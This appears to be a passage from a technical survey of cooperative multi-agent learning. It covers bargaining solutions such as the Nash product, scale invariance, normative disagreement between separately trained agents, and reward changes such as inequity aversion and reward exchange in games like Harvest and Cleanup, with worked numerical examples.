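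They didn't test lost messages either. If a missing message counts as a 0, random losses should slow learning without favouring any action. An agent that misses 10% of the messages from its nine partners would still register 39% of the unanimous signals.

Dishonest signals are a more serious threat. If Row sends a 1 only after exploiting Column, exploitation is the only outcome that both ever endorse, and Column commits to cooperating. With a threshold of 0.1, Column never endorses that outcome. The players then never endorse the same outcome, so neither has any counts from which to choose an action.

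## Bargaining between agents whose payoffs have no common scale

Suppose Agent 1 and Agent 2 must agree on one of three plans, and each gets 0 if they don't. The table gives their payoffs and three ways of scoring a plan.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan X** | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| **Plan Y** | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| **Plan Z** | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

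Both agents do better under any of the three plans than under disagreement, but switching from one plan to another always makes one agent worse off. If every switch needs unanimous acceptance, the agents will therefore keep whichever plan comes up first. Choosing among the plans requires a welfare function, and the obvious ones give different answers. The sum of payoffs is highest under X. Y is best under both the egalitarian criterion, which maximises the payoff of the worst-off agent, and the Nash product, which multiplies the agents' gains over disagreement.

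If Agent 2's payoffs are recorded in a unit one tenth as large, they become 20, 40 and 60. The sums are then 28, 45 and 61, so Z has the largest sum instead of X. The smaller payoffs under X, Y and Z are 8, 5 and 1, so the egalitarian criterion favors X instead of Y. The products are 160, 200 and 60, and Y still has the largest, because the new unit multiplied all three by ten.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also Y, whatever units the agents use. It divides each agent's gain by the largest gain that agent could get from any plan. With only a few plans, the solution is the one where the smaller of the two fractions is largest. Plan X gives Agent 1 100% of its largest gain and Agent 2 33%, Y gives them 63% and 67%, and Z gives them 13% and 100%. A new unit multiplies an agent's gain and its largest gain by the same factor, so the fractions stay the same.

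### Where the product comes from

The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that multiplying gains follows from four conditions. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) lists them as follows.

1. The solution is Pareto-optimal.
2. The solution doesn't depend on which agent we number first. If the agents' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
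3. Removing options that the agents would not have chosen doesn't change the solution.
4. Replacing an agent's payoff uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive, doesn't change which outcome is the solution.

Nash assumed that agents can also agree on a lottery between plans. For two agents, the fourth condition lets us choose units so that each agent gets 0 from disagreement and 1 from the outcome with the highest product. No available outcome can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because a lottery that gave such an outcome a small probability and otherwise led to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. In a larger problem where every pair of non-negative payoffs with a sum of at most 2 is available, the agents' positions are interchangeable, so the first two conditions make (1, 1) the solution. The actual problem contains (1, 1) and only lacks some of the other options, so by the third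 condition its solution is (1, 1) too.

With lotteries, the highest product in our example comes from choosing Y with probability 5/6 and X with probability 1/6. The agents then expect 5.5 and 3.67, and the product rises from 20 to 20.2.

The fourth condition lets the multiplier aᵢ differ between agents, so the solution can't depend on whose gains look larger. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) note in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that the usual reason for this condition is the assumption that comparisons between individuals are impossible.

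The product still weighs one agent against the other, using proportional changes in their gains. Moving from Y to X raises Agent 1's gain by 60% and halves Agent 2's. This multiplies the product by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so Y ranks above X. Arrow and Sen's theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers methods that compare two outcomes using only the payoffs in those outcomes, while the product also uses the payoffs from disagreement.

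The third condition can leave an agent worse off when one of its options improves. If Agent 2's payoff from plan X rose from 2 to 2.6, X's product would rise to 20.8. The agents would switch to X, and Agent 2's payoff would drop from 4 to 2.6. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would stay at Y. It replaces the third condition with the requirement that better options for an agent never hurt that agent, but they can still hurt the other agent, even if nobody would choose them. With the original payoffs, adding a plan W worth 40 to Agent 1 and nothing to Agent 2 would lower Agent 1's fractions to 20% for X and 13% for Y. The solution would move from Y to X, and Agent 2's payoff would drop from 4 to 2.

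### Moving the disagreement point

Both solutions measure gains from the disagreement point, so an agent can benefit from changing it. If Agent 1 could get 2.5 without an agreement, its gain would be 5.5 from X and 2.5 from Y. The product of the agents' gains would then be 11 for X and 10 for Y, so Agent 1 would get 8 from X instead of 5 from Y.

An agent can also use a threat to get a better outcome. Suppose Agent 1 can make Agent 2 lose 2 if the talks fail. Agent 2's gains are then 4 from X, 6 from Y and 8 from Z, so the products are 32, 30 and 8, and X wins again. Agent 1 benefits from the threat without carrying it out. Maximizing the sum avoids this weakness, because subtracting the disagreement payoffs changes every plan's total by the same amount.

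Measuring disagreement payoffs by watching how agents behave without an agreement gives them a reason to behave badly while being watched. If current behaviour is the disagreement point, the product protects an agent that already exploits others, as the veto did.

One alternative is to compute the disagreement point from a rule that no agent controls. In *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, Aldridge (2026) assigns objects to agents and sets each agent's disagreement payoff to what it would expect from a random assignment. This removes threats, but agents can still gain by lying about their preferences. In one example, an agent raises its true payoff from 6.04 to 6.38 by misreporting how much it cares about two features of the objects. This particular lie is possible because Aldridge's algorithm reduces each agent's preferences to a single score, but maximizing the product exactly doesn't prevent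 lying either. In our example, Agent 1 gains nothing by multiplying all its payoffs by ten, but if it claims that Y is worth only 3 to it, the product for Y drops to 12 and X is chosen.

### Small gains and noisy payoffs

Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, which is what training methods usually do. An error of size s in a gain of size g changes the gain's logarithm by about s/g, so an error of a given size matters more when the gain is small.

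In the earlier example with payoffs of 1 or 5, comparing two averages of 100 episodes each gave an error with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the true gain is 4, an error of that size shifts the logarithm of the measured gain by 0.07. If the true gain is 0.5, it raises the logarithm by 0.45 or lowers it by 0.8, and about 4% of the time the measured gain is negative and has no logarithm. Noise in one agent's small gain can therefore outweigh real differences in the other agents' gains.

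When payoffs are noisy, we must also choose whether to average them before or after multiplying. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) trains one agent to serve several users and scores outcomes by the geometric mean of the users' payoffs, which for two users is the square root of the product. Suppose one policy gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, and another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. If we average each user's payoffs first, the random policy scores 0.5, slightly more than the other policy. If we score each episode and then average, the random policy scores 0, because one user gets nothing in every episode.

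Fan and colleagues use the second method because they don't want to call a policy fair if every episode is unfair. But this method also penalises harmless noise. If mutual cooperation independently pays each agent 1 or 5 with equal probability, the average payoff is 3 but the average geometric mean is about 2.6, so a certain payoff of 2.8 each would score higher. The second method is also harder to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that even in a deterministic environment, getting arbitrarily close to the best policy is intractable in general. Their learning algorithm has to track what each user has already received, since a user who has had little so far should get more weight in the next decision.

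### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

So far we have assumed that someone picks a single welfare function for all the agents. Stastny and colleagues ask what happens when developers train their agents separately, each with its own idea of a fair outcome, and the agents meet only after training. They call a conflict between these ideas normative disagreement.

The simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, Player 1 gets 4 and Player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. The sum of payoffs is highest when both choose Bach, the egalitarian criterion selects Stravinsky, and the Nash product is highest with an even mix of the two, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. This disagreement disappears in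 a symmetric version with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), where every welfare function that treats the players alike selects a fair coin toss.

Stastny and colleagues tested two learning methods that achieve cooperation in ordinary social dilemmas. In LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a form of opponent shaping, each learner estimates how its own learning step will change its partner's next one, without using an explicit welfare function. The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to minimise the partner's payoff. An agent plays the first policy until it detects that its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy, then punishes the partner for a while with the second. When the researchers estimated this gain by simulating many moves ahead, the estimates were so noisy that agents punished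 partners who had done nothing wrong, so they compared only immediate payoffs.

The researchers gave tit-for-tat agents either the plain sum of payoffs or the sum minus a penalty for inequality. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports average payoffs per round in the repeated concert game from 40 training runs per method.

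| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, both with the sum, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both with the sum, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both with the inequality penalty, together or separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one with each welfare function | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |

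In Bach or Stravinsky, agents with different welfare functions fail to coordinate because one always chooses Bach and the other always chooses Stravinsky. Both would do better if one of them gave in. LOLA agents lose about half their payoffs when paired with a partner from another training run, because different runs settle on Bach, on Stravinsky or on alternating between them, even with the same algorithm and game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained LOLA agents all cooperated, because that game has only one obvious way to cooperate.

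The tit-for-tat results for training on the sum look somewhat better than they should. This training sometimes produced the egalitarian outcome instead, and the published study reports that the researchers discarded those runs.

Both of these welfare functions require comparable payoffs, which creates another way to fail that the experiments didn't cover. Suppose both developers choose the sum, but one of them records Player 2's payoffs in a unit one tenth as large. That developer calculates totals of 14 for Bach and 22 for Stravinsky, so its agent insists on Stravinsky while the other insists on Bach. If both developers had used the Nash product with the same disagreement point, the difference in units would not have mattered.

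### Flexible agents and stubborn partners

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow more than one idea of fairness. Their version of tit-for-tat has a set of welfare functions and starts by following one. If its partner seems to follow a different one, the agent draws again from its set. It punishes only behaviour that normative disagreement can't explain.

They tested this in a grid game with two kinds of coins. The players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one benefits more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a disagreement coin. The sum is highest if the players take only cooperation coins, while the inequality penalty favours letting the disadvantaged player occasionally take a disagreement coin. The next table gives a score that is 0 when cooperation fails and 1 when the outcome is the best possible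 under at least one of the two welfare functions.

| | Partner uses the sum | Partner uses the inequality penalty | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses the sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Agent uses the inequality penalty** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Agent accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Only one of the two mismatched pairings fails, probably because the game is asymmetric. If the advantaged player uses the sum as its welfare function, it treats its partner's taking of disagreement coins as defection and punishes it. If the welfare functions are swapped, the advantaged player would tolerate this, but its partner doesn't take any disagreement coins. In the pairing that fails, making one agent flexible raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent is flexible.

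A stubborn agent can exploit a flexible one. Stastny and colleagues show this in a draft, using a simple protocol for the concert game. Each player announces which welfare functions it accepts, and the protocol picks one at random from those that both accept. If there are none, each player insists on its favourite. The payoffs below leave out announcements that make no sense for a player.

| | Player 2 insists on the inequality penalty | Player 2 accepts either |
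|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on the sum** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If Player 2 is flexible, Player 1 gets 4 by insisting and 3 by being flexible, so it insists. Player 2 also gains by insisting against a flexible partner, getting 2 instead of 1.5. But a player whose partner insists does better by giving in, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma between annealers and hill-climbers, where refusing to concede was always better. The stable outcomes are therefore those in which exactly one player insists, plus one in which each insists with probability 1/3. In this last case, they fail to agree one time in nine and average 2.67 and 1.33, less than the 3 and 1.5 they would get if both were always flexible.

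Better training can't remove this tradeoff entirely. Suppose each player uses a policy from an equilibrium for its favourite welfare function. Player 1 can't get more than 2, because it would then gain by deviating from the equilibrium that Player 2 prefers. By the same reasoning, Player 2 can't get more than 1. The tit-for-tat agents got 0 each, so their payoffs could improve, but to at most (2, 1). Stastny and colleagues conclude that a policy that exceeds this limit against players with other welfare functions must be exploitable.

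All of this assumes that each agent knows its partner's payoffs exactly. If payoffs were noisy or secret, an agent would also have trouble telling whether its partner was exploiting it or had a different idea of fairness.

### The Nash product as a training rule

A trainer who controls all the policies can avoid a clash of welfare functions by applying the Nash product to every training step. Navon and colleagues do this for a single model that learns several tasks. They treat each task as a player, each possible step as an agreement, and taking no step as the disagreement point. If gᵢ is the gradient of task i's performance and Δ is the step, the task's gain is approximately gᵢ·Δ. Their method, Nash-MTL, looks for the step of limited length that maximises

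log(g₁·Δ) + log(g₂·Δ) + … + log(gₖ·Δ).

Up to its length, the best step is a weighted sum of the gradients, Δ = α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ, with positive weights that satisfy

GᵀGα = 1/α,

where the columns of G are the gradients and 1/α means taking the reciprocal of each weight. In other words, each task's weight is 1 divided by its gain. If the other tasks' gradients work against a task, its weight rises to compensate.

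We can apply this to the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where one trainer controlled both policies. At mutual defection, Row's gradient is (−1, 4) and Column's is (4, −1). The equation gives both a weight of 1/3, so the step is (1, 1), and both players become more cooperative at the same rate. If Row's payoffs are ten times larger, its gradient becomes (−10, 40) and its weight drops to 1/30, so the step is still (1, 1). Training ends in mutual cooperation whichever unit we use for Row's payoffs. With multiple-gradient descent, the same change of unit left Row with 1.31 and Column with 4.13.

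For two tasks, the rule is equivalent to dividing each gradient by its length and adding the results, much as Li and colleagues did. With more tasks, it also accounts for how the gradients interact.

To find out how much scale invariance contributes, Navon and colleagues included a simple baseline that adds up the logarithms of the tasks' losses, where a loss measures how badly the model does on a task. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change the baseline's gradients, but it ignores conflicts between tasks. The table gives the average percentage by which each method performed worse than models trained on one task each, so lower is better.

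| Method | 11 properties of molecules | 3 tasks on indoor images |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of losses | 177.6 | 5.59 |
| Sum of logarithms of losses | 77.8 | 4.39 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 120.5 | 1.38 |
| Nash-MTL | 62.0 | −4.04 |

For the molecules, where the losses differ greatly in size, scale invariance accounts for most of the improvement over the plain sum. For the images it accounts for little, so the gain must come mainly from how the method handles conflicting gradients. These results are averages over three runs. Navon and colleagues also trained a simulated robot on ten tasks. Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as separate policies for each task (90%). Computing the weights at every step made training more than five times slower than ordinary joint training, but recomputing them only every 100 steps removed nearly all the extra time and still gave a success rate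 of 87%.

The method shares the weaknesses of the product of gains. It moves the disagreement point with every step, so the final result need not maximize the product of gains measured from the start of training. Like multiple-gradient descent, it also stalls if Row is already exploiting Column. As training approaches a point where no step improves every task, the attainable gains shrink and the weights grow without limit. Noise in the gradients should be most harmful there. Separate agents could also lie about their gradients or threaten to leave, which tasks can't do.

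### When a shared unit carries information

Scale invariance is desirable only if the scale of the payoffs carries no information. In an example from *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024), two agents want the same indivisible item, and one would pay $100 for it while the other would pay $50. It seems reasonable to give it to the agent who would pay more, but a scale-invariant rule has to treat this case like one in which both would pay $50. Maximizing the Nash product means tossing a fair coin in both cases, so the average value in the first case is $75 instead of $100. Peitler therefore drops scale invariance when payoffs represent willingness to pay, and derives the rule of maximizing the unweighted sum of payoffs from the remaining conditions.

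Willingness to pay gives the agents' payoffs a common unit, but it also reflects how much money each agent has. An agent with a larger budget may offer more for something it needs less. Whether adding up their offers is fair depends on whether the designer wants a dollar to count equally for every agent. This question doesn't arise for scores from separately designed reward functions, because they have no common unit.

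Peitler also objects to the Nash product on grounds that don't depend on comparing payoffs. The product can rank a lottery strictly above each of its possible results, as it did when we mixed X and Y. Standard decision theory rules this out for an individual, since a lottery can't be better than the best thing it might produce. In Peitler's extreme case, a randomising device destroys the item with some probability and otherwise assigns it by a fair coin toss. Giving the item to either agent outright has a product of 0, so the device scores higher even if it destroys the item 99% of the time. Defenders of the coin toss reply that an equal chance is itself a form of fairness. Peitler answers that much of the coin toss's appeal comes from other things, such as agents' feelings about the procedure or protection against a biased arbitrator.

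Relative utilitarianism, which Peitler recommends as an alternative for payoffs without a common unit, is also scale-invariant. It divides each agent's gain by its best possible gain and adds up the fractions. For our three plans, the totals are 1.33 for X, 1.29 for Y and 1.13 for Z in either unit. The rule therefore picks X, while the Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution pick Y, so refusing to compare raw payoffs doesn't settle the choice. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. If we add plan W, worth 40 to Agent 1 and nothing to Agent 2, Agent 1's fractions shrink and the rule switches from X to Z. Gaining an attractive option thus reduces Agent 1's payoff from 8 to 1, whereas the same option helped it under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

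Peitler also describes a procedure that discourages exaggeration. Each agent proposes a plan and states what fraction of each agent's best possible gain it provides. If two proposals differ, the one whose stated fractions have the higher total goes to a vote. An agent that rejects it gets its own favourite plan with a probability equal to the fraction stated for that agent, and otherwise there is no agreement. Suppose Agent 2's best possible gain is 6, and Agent 1 proposes X, claiming that it gives Agent 2 half of that gain when it actually gives a third. Rejecting X gives Agent 2 a 50% chance of 6, or 3 on average, while accepting gives it only 2, so the inflated claim fails. The procedure lets an arbitrator reach a fair result without knowing anyone's payoffs, but the agents have to know each other's.

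If agents can pay each other, the Nash product can use the information in a shared unit. The agent who values the item at $100 can take it and pay the other $50, which leaves each with a gain of $50 and a product of 2,500. Giving the item to the other agent, who values it at $50, allows a product of at most 625. Maximizing the product therefore gives the item to the agent who would pay more, even if we recorded one agent's payoffs in cents.

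## Changing the rewards in simulated commons

A trainer can use a bargaining solution to choose which outcome to aim for, but doesn't always control every agent's policy. When agents learn separately, a designer can still change the reward each one learns to increase. Researchers have tested many such changes in small video games about shared resources.

### Apples, a river and unfamiliar partners

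In Harvest, which we introduced when discussing MATE, agents on a grid get 1 point for each apple they eat. In a common version, an empty spot has a 5% chance per step of regrowing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one, and none if there are no apples nearby. Whoever eats the last apple in a patch gets 1 point, but the group loses every apple that would have grown there.

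In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and once it covers 40% of the water, no apples grow in the nearby field. An agent has to leave the field to clean the river and earns nothing for cleaning, so each agent does best if the others clean. In many versions of both games, agents can also fine each other, which takes 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target.

These games have no single "defect" move, so researchers use a Schelling diagram to check that a game is a social dilemma. The diagram plots what one more agent would get by cooperating or by acting selfishly, given how many of the others cooperate.

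*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a suite of such games, most with about eight players. In its tests, agents play a game they know with a "background population" of partners they have never met, and they cannot learn as they play. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that these unfamiliar partners typically play alongside agents from the population under test. Such a test can reveal whether agents cooperate only with partners they trained with. Most of the experiments below use the games without this test.

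### Envy and guilt as penalties

In 2018, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind turned a formula from behavioural economics into a training reward, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. If there are N agents and agent i's own payoff is rᵢ, it trains on

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents j. The α term, which the researchers liken to envy, penalises an agent for being behind others. The β term, which they liken to guilt, penalises it for being ahead. Since payoffs in these games arrive at different times, the penalties compare running totals in which older payoffs gradually fade.

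In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, guilt lowers an exploiter's reward from 5 to 5 − 5β, which is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation once β is at least 0.4. But cooperating with a defector still gives less than defecting, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Envy gives agents that have fallen behind a reason to harm those ahead, but doesn't reduce the temptation to exploit a cooperator. It therefore helps only if the harmed agents learn to stop exploiting others.

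Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents. In Cleanup, guilt helped but envy did not. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them cleaned consistently and the group's total payoff was high. Cleaning is the quickest way to reduce guilt because it produces apples for agents that are behind. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped a lot even when only one agent had it. That agent fined those who took too many apples, and the group learned to hold back. The fines were wasteful because the two agents involved in each one together lost as much reward as 51 apples provide.

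Delaying the penalties removed their benefit. They seem to work by immediately punishing behaviour that does harm much later.

Agents with the guilt penalty were easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to have the penalty. Envy can also lead agents to destroy rewards without gaining any. In another small game, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples but gave them none. A rule requiring every agent to accept the change would have blocked it.

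### What a smaller unit does to envy

Both penalties subtract one agent's payoff from another's, so they require comparable payoffs. The table shows Column's training reward in the one-round prisoner's dilemma with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that worked best for Hughes and colleagues. In the last column, we record Row's payoffs in a unit one tenth as large, which multiplies the numbers by ten.

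| Outcome | Same unit for both | Row's unit one tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | −132 |
| Column exploits Row | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Row exploits Column | −25 | −250 |
| Both defect | 1 | −44 |

With the new unit, Row appears to get 30 from mutual cooperation while Column gets 3. The envy penalty for this gap of 27 reduces Column's reward by 135 points. Mutual defection leaves a gap of only 9, so Column now prefers it to mutual cooperation.

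Payoff noise can have the same effect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 or 5 with equal chance, drawn independently. Column is then 4 points behind a quarter of the time and 4 points ahead a quarter of the time. Its average envy penalty is 5 and its average guilt penalty is 0.05, so its average reward from mutual cooperation drops from 3 to −2.05, below the 1 it gets from mutual defection. Rounds ahead don't cancel rounds behind, because Column is penalized for both. Comparing totals over many rounds would reduce this problem. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that relying on outcomes instead of predictions is a weakness in highly random environments.

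### Correcting for agents that differ

Even when payoffs are in the same unit, agents that behave identically may get different amounts. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom has a prior conviction that adds five years to every possible sentence. That prisoner serves at least five years, while the other serves at most three. A penalty on the raw difference between their payoffs therefore treats the prisoner with the conviction as disadvantaged, even when that prisoner exploits the other.

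They replace each agent's running total e with its position in that agent's own range,

(e − lowest e so far)/(highest e so far − lowest e so far).

In the example, both prisoners' positions are then 0.67 when they cooperate and 0.33 when they defect, so neither envies the other. Changing an agent's unit or zero point doesn't affect its position, which also solves the problem in the table above. But the formula still treats one agent's full range as equal to another's. It is also sensitive to noise, because one freak payoff can stretch an agent's range and make its later payoffs look small.

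The researchers also gave each agent its own weight on the penalties, so that agents with more influence face a stricter standard. Agents no longer need to see everyone's payoffs. Instead, each agent sees the positions of the agents in view, and those agents pass on their latest information about the rest.

The tests used versions of Coins (called Coin in the MATE experiments) and Harvest in which half the agents got 0.5 per item and the other half 1.5. Coins had two agents and Harvest ten, and each result combines ten training runs. In Coins, naive learners took coins of both colours and had average returns near zero. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but agents, especially the high-reward one, kept taking their partner's coins. With the corrected penalties, both agents collected only their own coins.

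In Harvest, ordinary inequity aversion penalised low-reward agents so heavily that they stopped moving, and high-reward agents took the remaining apples. In the appendix to *Fairness over Equality*, α is 3 and each running total keeps 89% of its value from one step to the next. With these settings, we estimate that if all ten agents collected apples at the same rate, a low-reward agent's envy penalty would be about 30 times what it earned from apples.

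Demir and colleagues also tested social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio of its own payoff to the others' average departs from a target of one to one. Agents could fire a beam that briefly removes other agents. Under this penalty, low-reward and high-reward agents used the beam about equally often, but low-reward agents aimed it at high-reward ones, which narrowed the gap in payoffs. This pattern disappeared when the penalty was corrected. Corrected penalties also increased cooperation when agents had equal payoffs per item but differed in ability, for example when some had a wider beam.

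These experiments don't show how much each change contributed. The researchers also set the agents' weights by hand, giving the high-reward agent in Coins a weight of 12 for envy and guilt and the low-reward agent a weight of 4. Choosing these weights means deciding how much each agent owes the others, so the designer still has to compare agents even though the formula no longer compares their raw payoffs.

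### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, reward agents both for others' gains and for equality. (The manuscript has a 2022 conference header but appeared online in July 2026.) With two agents whose returns from the current step onward are R₁ and R₂, agent 1 trains on

u = (wR₁^ρ + (1 − w)R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ),

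where w is the weight on its own return and ρ is at most 1. A second term of the same form handles negative returns. When ρ is 1, u is a weighted sum and inequality doesn't matter. (The paper says this of ρ = 0, which is a mistake.) Lower values penalise inequality more, and as ρ falls without limit, u approaches the smaller return. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a weighted product, which ranks outcomes the same way in any unit, as the Nash product does.

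In Cleanup, the researchers used w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, the noisy mutual cooperation described above is worth 2.74 on average instead of 3, a much smaller loss than under inequity aversion. But Column's choice still depends on the unit used for Row's payoffs. If Row defects, Column scores 1 for defecting and 0.84 for cooperating, so Column defects too. If Row's numbers are ten times larger, these scores become 5.6 and 8.4, so Column cooperates and lets Row exploit it.

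The next table shows results for two agents in Cleanup, from ten training runs per method. The cleaning beam failed half the time, an action error that made it harder for one agent to keep the river clean. An equality of 1 means equal payoffs, and 0 means that one agent gets everything.

| Agents trained on | Total payoff per step | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
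| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 |
| Average of both payoffs | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Own payoff | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Own payoff with inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 |

Agents trained to increase the average payoff got a lower total than agents trained on altruism and fairness, even though raising the average also raises the total. In each of their runs, one agent cleaned while the other ate nearly all the apples, and they never learned a better arrangement. The fairness term apparently helped the other agents find one. When the beam always worked, both agents cleaned in only 6 of 10 runs with altruism and fairness, perhaps because one agent could then do more of the cleaning.

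Wei and colleagues also varied the two parameters separately. Giving more weight to the partner's return increased the total amount of cleaning, while a stronger preference for equality mostly changed how evenly the agents shared it. In Harvest, the combined method had a total payoff of 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents rewarded with the average payoff and 0.49 for selfish agents. Those figures come from a single random seed, and payoffs were nearly equal under every method, so there was little inequality to reduce.

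*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) also combines the two aims. It criticises existing fairness methods for rewarding fair behaviour at each moment but neglecting fairness over the whole game.

### How much reward agents must exchange

Instead of adding penalties, agents can agree to exchange a fixed share of their payoffs. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure how much they have to exchange before selfish learning leads to the best outcome for the group. If each of n agents keeps a share s of its return and divides the rest equally among the others, agent i ends up with

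sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ Rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other agents. The self-interest level s* is the largest s at which every agent still does better by cooperating, so the least share they must exchange is 1 − s*. At s = 1/n, each agent gets an equal share of the total.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so it cooperates if s is below 3/5. Facing a defector, it gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates if s is below 4/5. Both conditions must hold, so the self-interest level is 0.6 and the agents must exchange at least 40% of their payoffs.

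This result also depends on the unit. If Row's payoffs are recorded as numbers ten times larger, Row gets 30s + 3(1 − s) from mutual cooperation and 50s from exploiting Column. It prefers cooperation only if s is below 0.13, so it would have to give away about 87% of its payoffs. An equal split wouldn't be enough, because exploitation now has the higher recorded total.

No such formula is available for the grid games, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training. They first trained agents selfishly while adding players one at a time, then continued training while lowering s in steps. This is a demanding test because the agents have to unlearn selfish behaviour. The estimate is the largest s whose average total payoff over five runs is not statistically worse than the best.

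| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Least share exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 67 to 71% |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 71 to 75% |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | none | none |

In Commons Harvest, the total payoff averaged 295 when agents kept 33% and 540 when they kept 29%. At 33%, totals varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 171. Such noise could make the estimate too high, because it makes a lower average harder to distinguish from the best. In both games, though, the level chosen also had the highest average.

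The shares given away look larger than in the prisoner's dilemma mainly because there are more agents to share with. An agent that keeps 29% of its reward among seven players still counts its own payoff about 2.5 times as much as any one partner's. The ratio is 2 in Clean Up and 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du, Leibo and Luck, 2023) had introduced the measure for simpler games and found that adding participants makes some dilemmas much harder to resolve but not others.

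After training with exchange in Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner. It ate no apples and got its reward from its share of the others'. Without exchange, several agents cleaned at the start, then went to the field and stayed there until the apples ran out.

Externality Mushrooms turned out not to be a social dilemma. Agents can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 divided among all players. Eating a mushroom makes more of its colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat them too. Eating green mushrooms therefore benefits even a selfish agent, but agents trained from scratch with all five players didn't learn to do it. Agents that started training with fewer players did, because each player's share of a green mushroom was larger. The poor results came from how hard the behaviour was to learn, and exchanging rewards didn't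 improve them.

Reward exchange doesn't protect an agent from partners who keep all their own rewards. To check whether Commons Harvest is a dilemma, Willis and colleagues put agents trained with exchange in the same game as agents trained selfishly in a separate run. Whatever the mix, an agent got more of the game's own payoff by behaving selfishly. Language models trained on summed rewards can be exploited for the same reason, since they learn to help partners whether or not those partners help them.

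### The noise in a shared reward

When agents share their payoffs, they also share the noise in them. Suppose each of n agents has payoff noise with standard deviation σ, independent of the others'. The variances add, so the total has standard deviation σ√n. With nine agents and σ = 2, the total's standard deviation is 6. If one agent's action raises its own payoff by 0.1, it also raises the total by 0.1, but the agent needs nine times as many episodes to detect the increase in the total as in its own payoff. Using the average instead of the total doesn't help, because it divides both the effect and the noise by n. If all agents have the same noise, as when bad weather ruins every harvest, the standard deviation of the total grows with n instead of √n.

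With partial exchange in a group of seven, where each agent keeps 25% of its own payoff, an agent needs 2.5 times as many episodes to detect an effect on that payoff as it would if it saw only that payoff. With an equal split, it needs seven times as many. To detect an effect on one partner's payoff, it needs ten times as many with partial exchange and seven times as many with an equal split. Willis and colleagues got their best results at the self-interest level, not with an equal split, and suggest that a larger individual incentive makes it easier for agents to learn which of their actions mattered. The calculation supports this explanation only for actions that mainly affect the agent itself.

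### Rewarding language-model agents for their contribution

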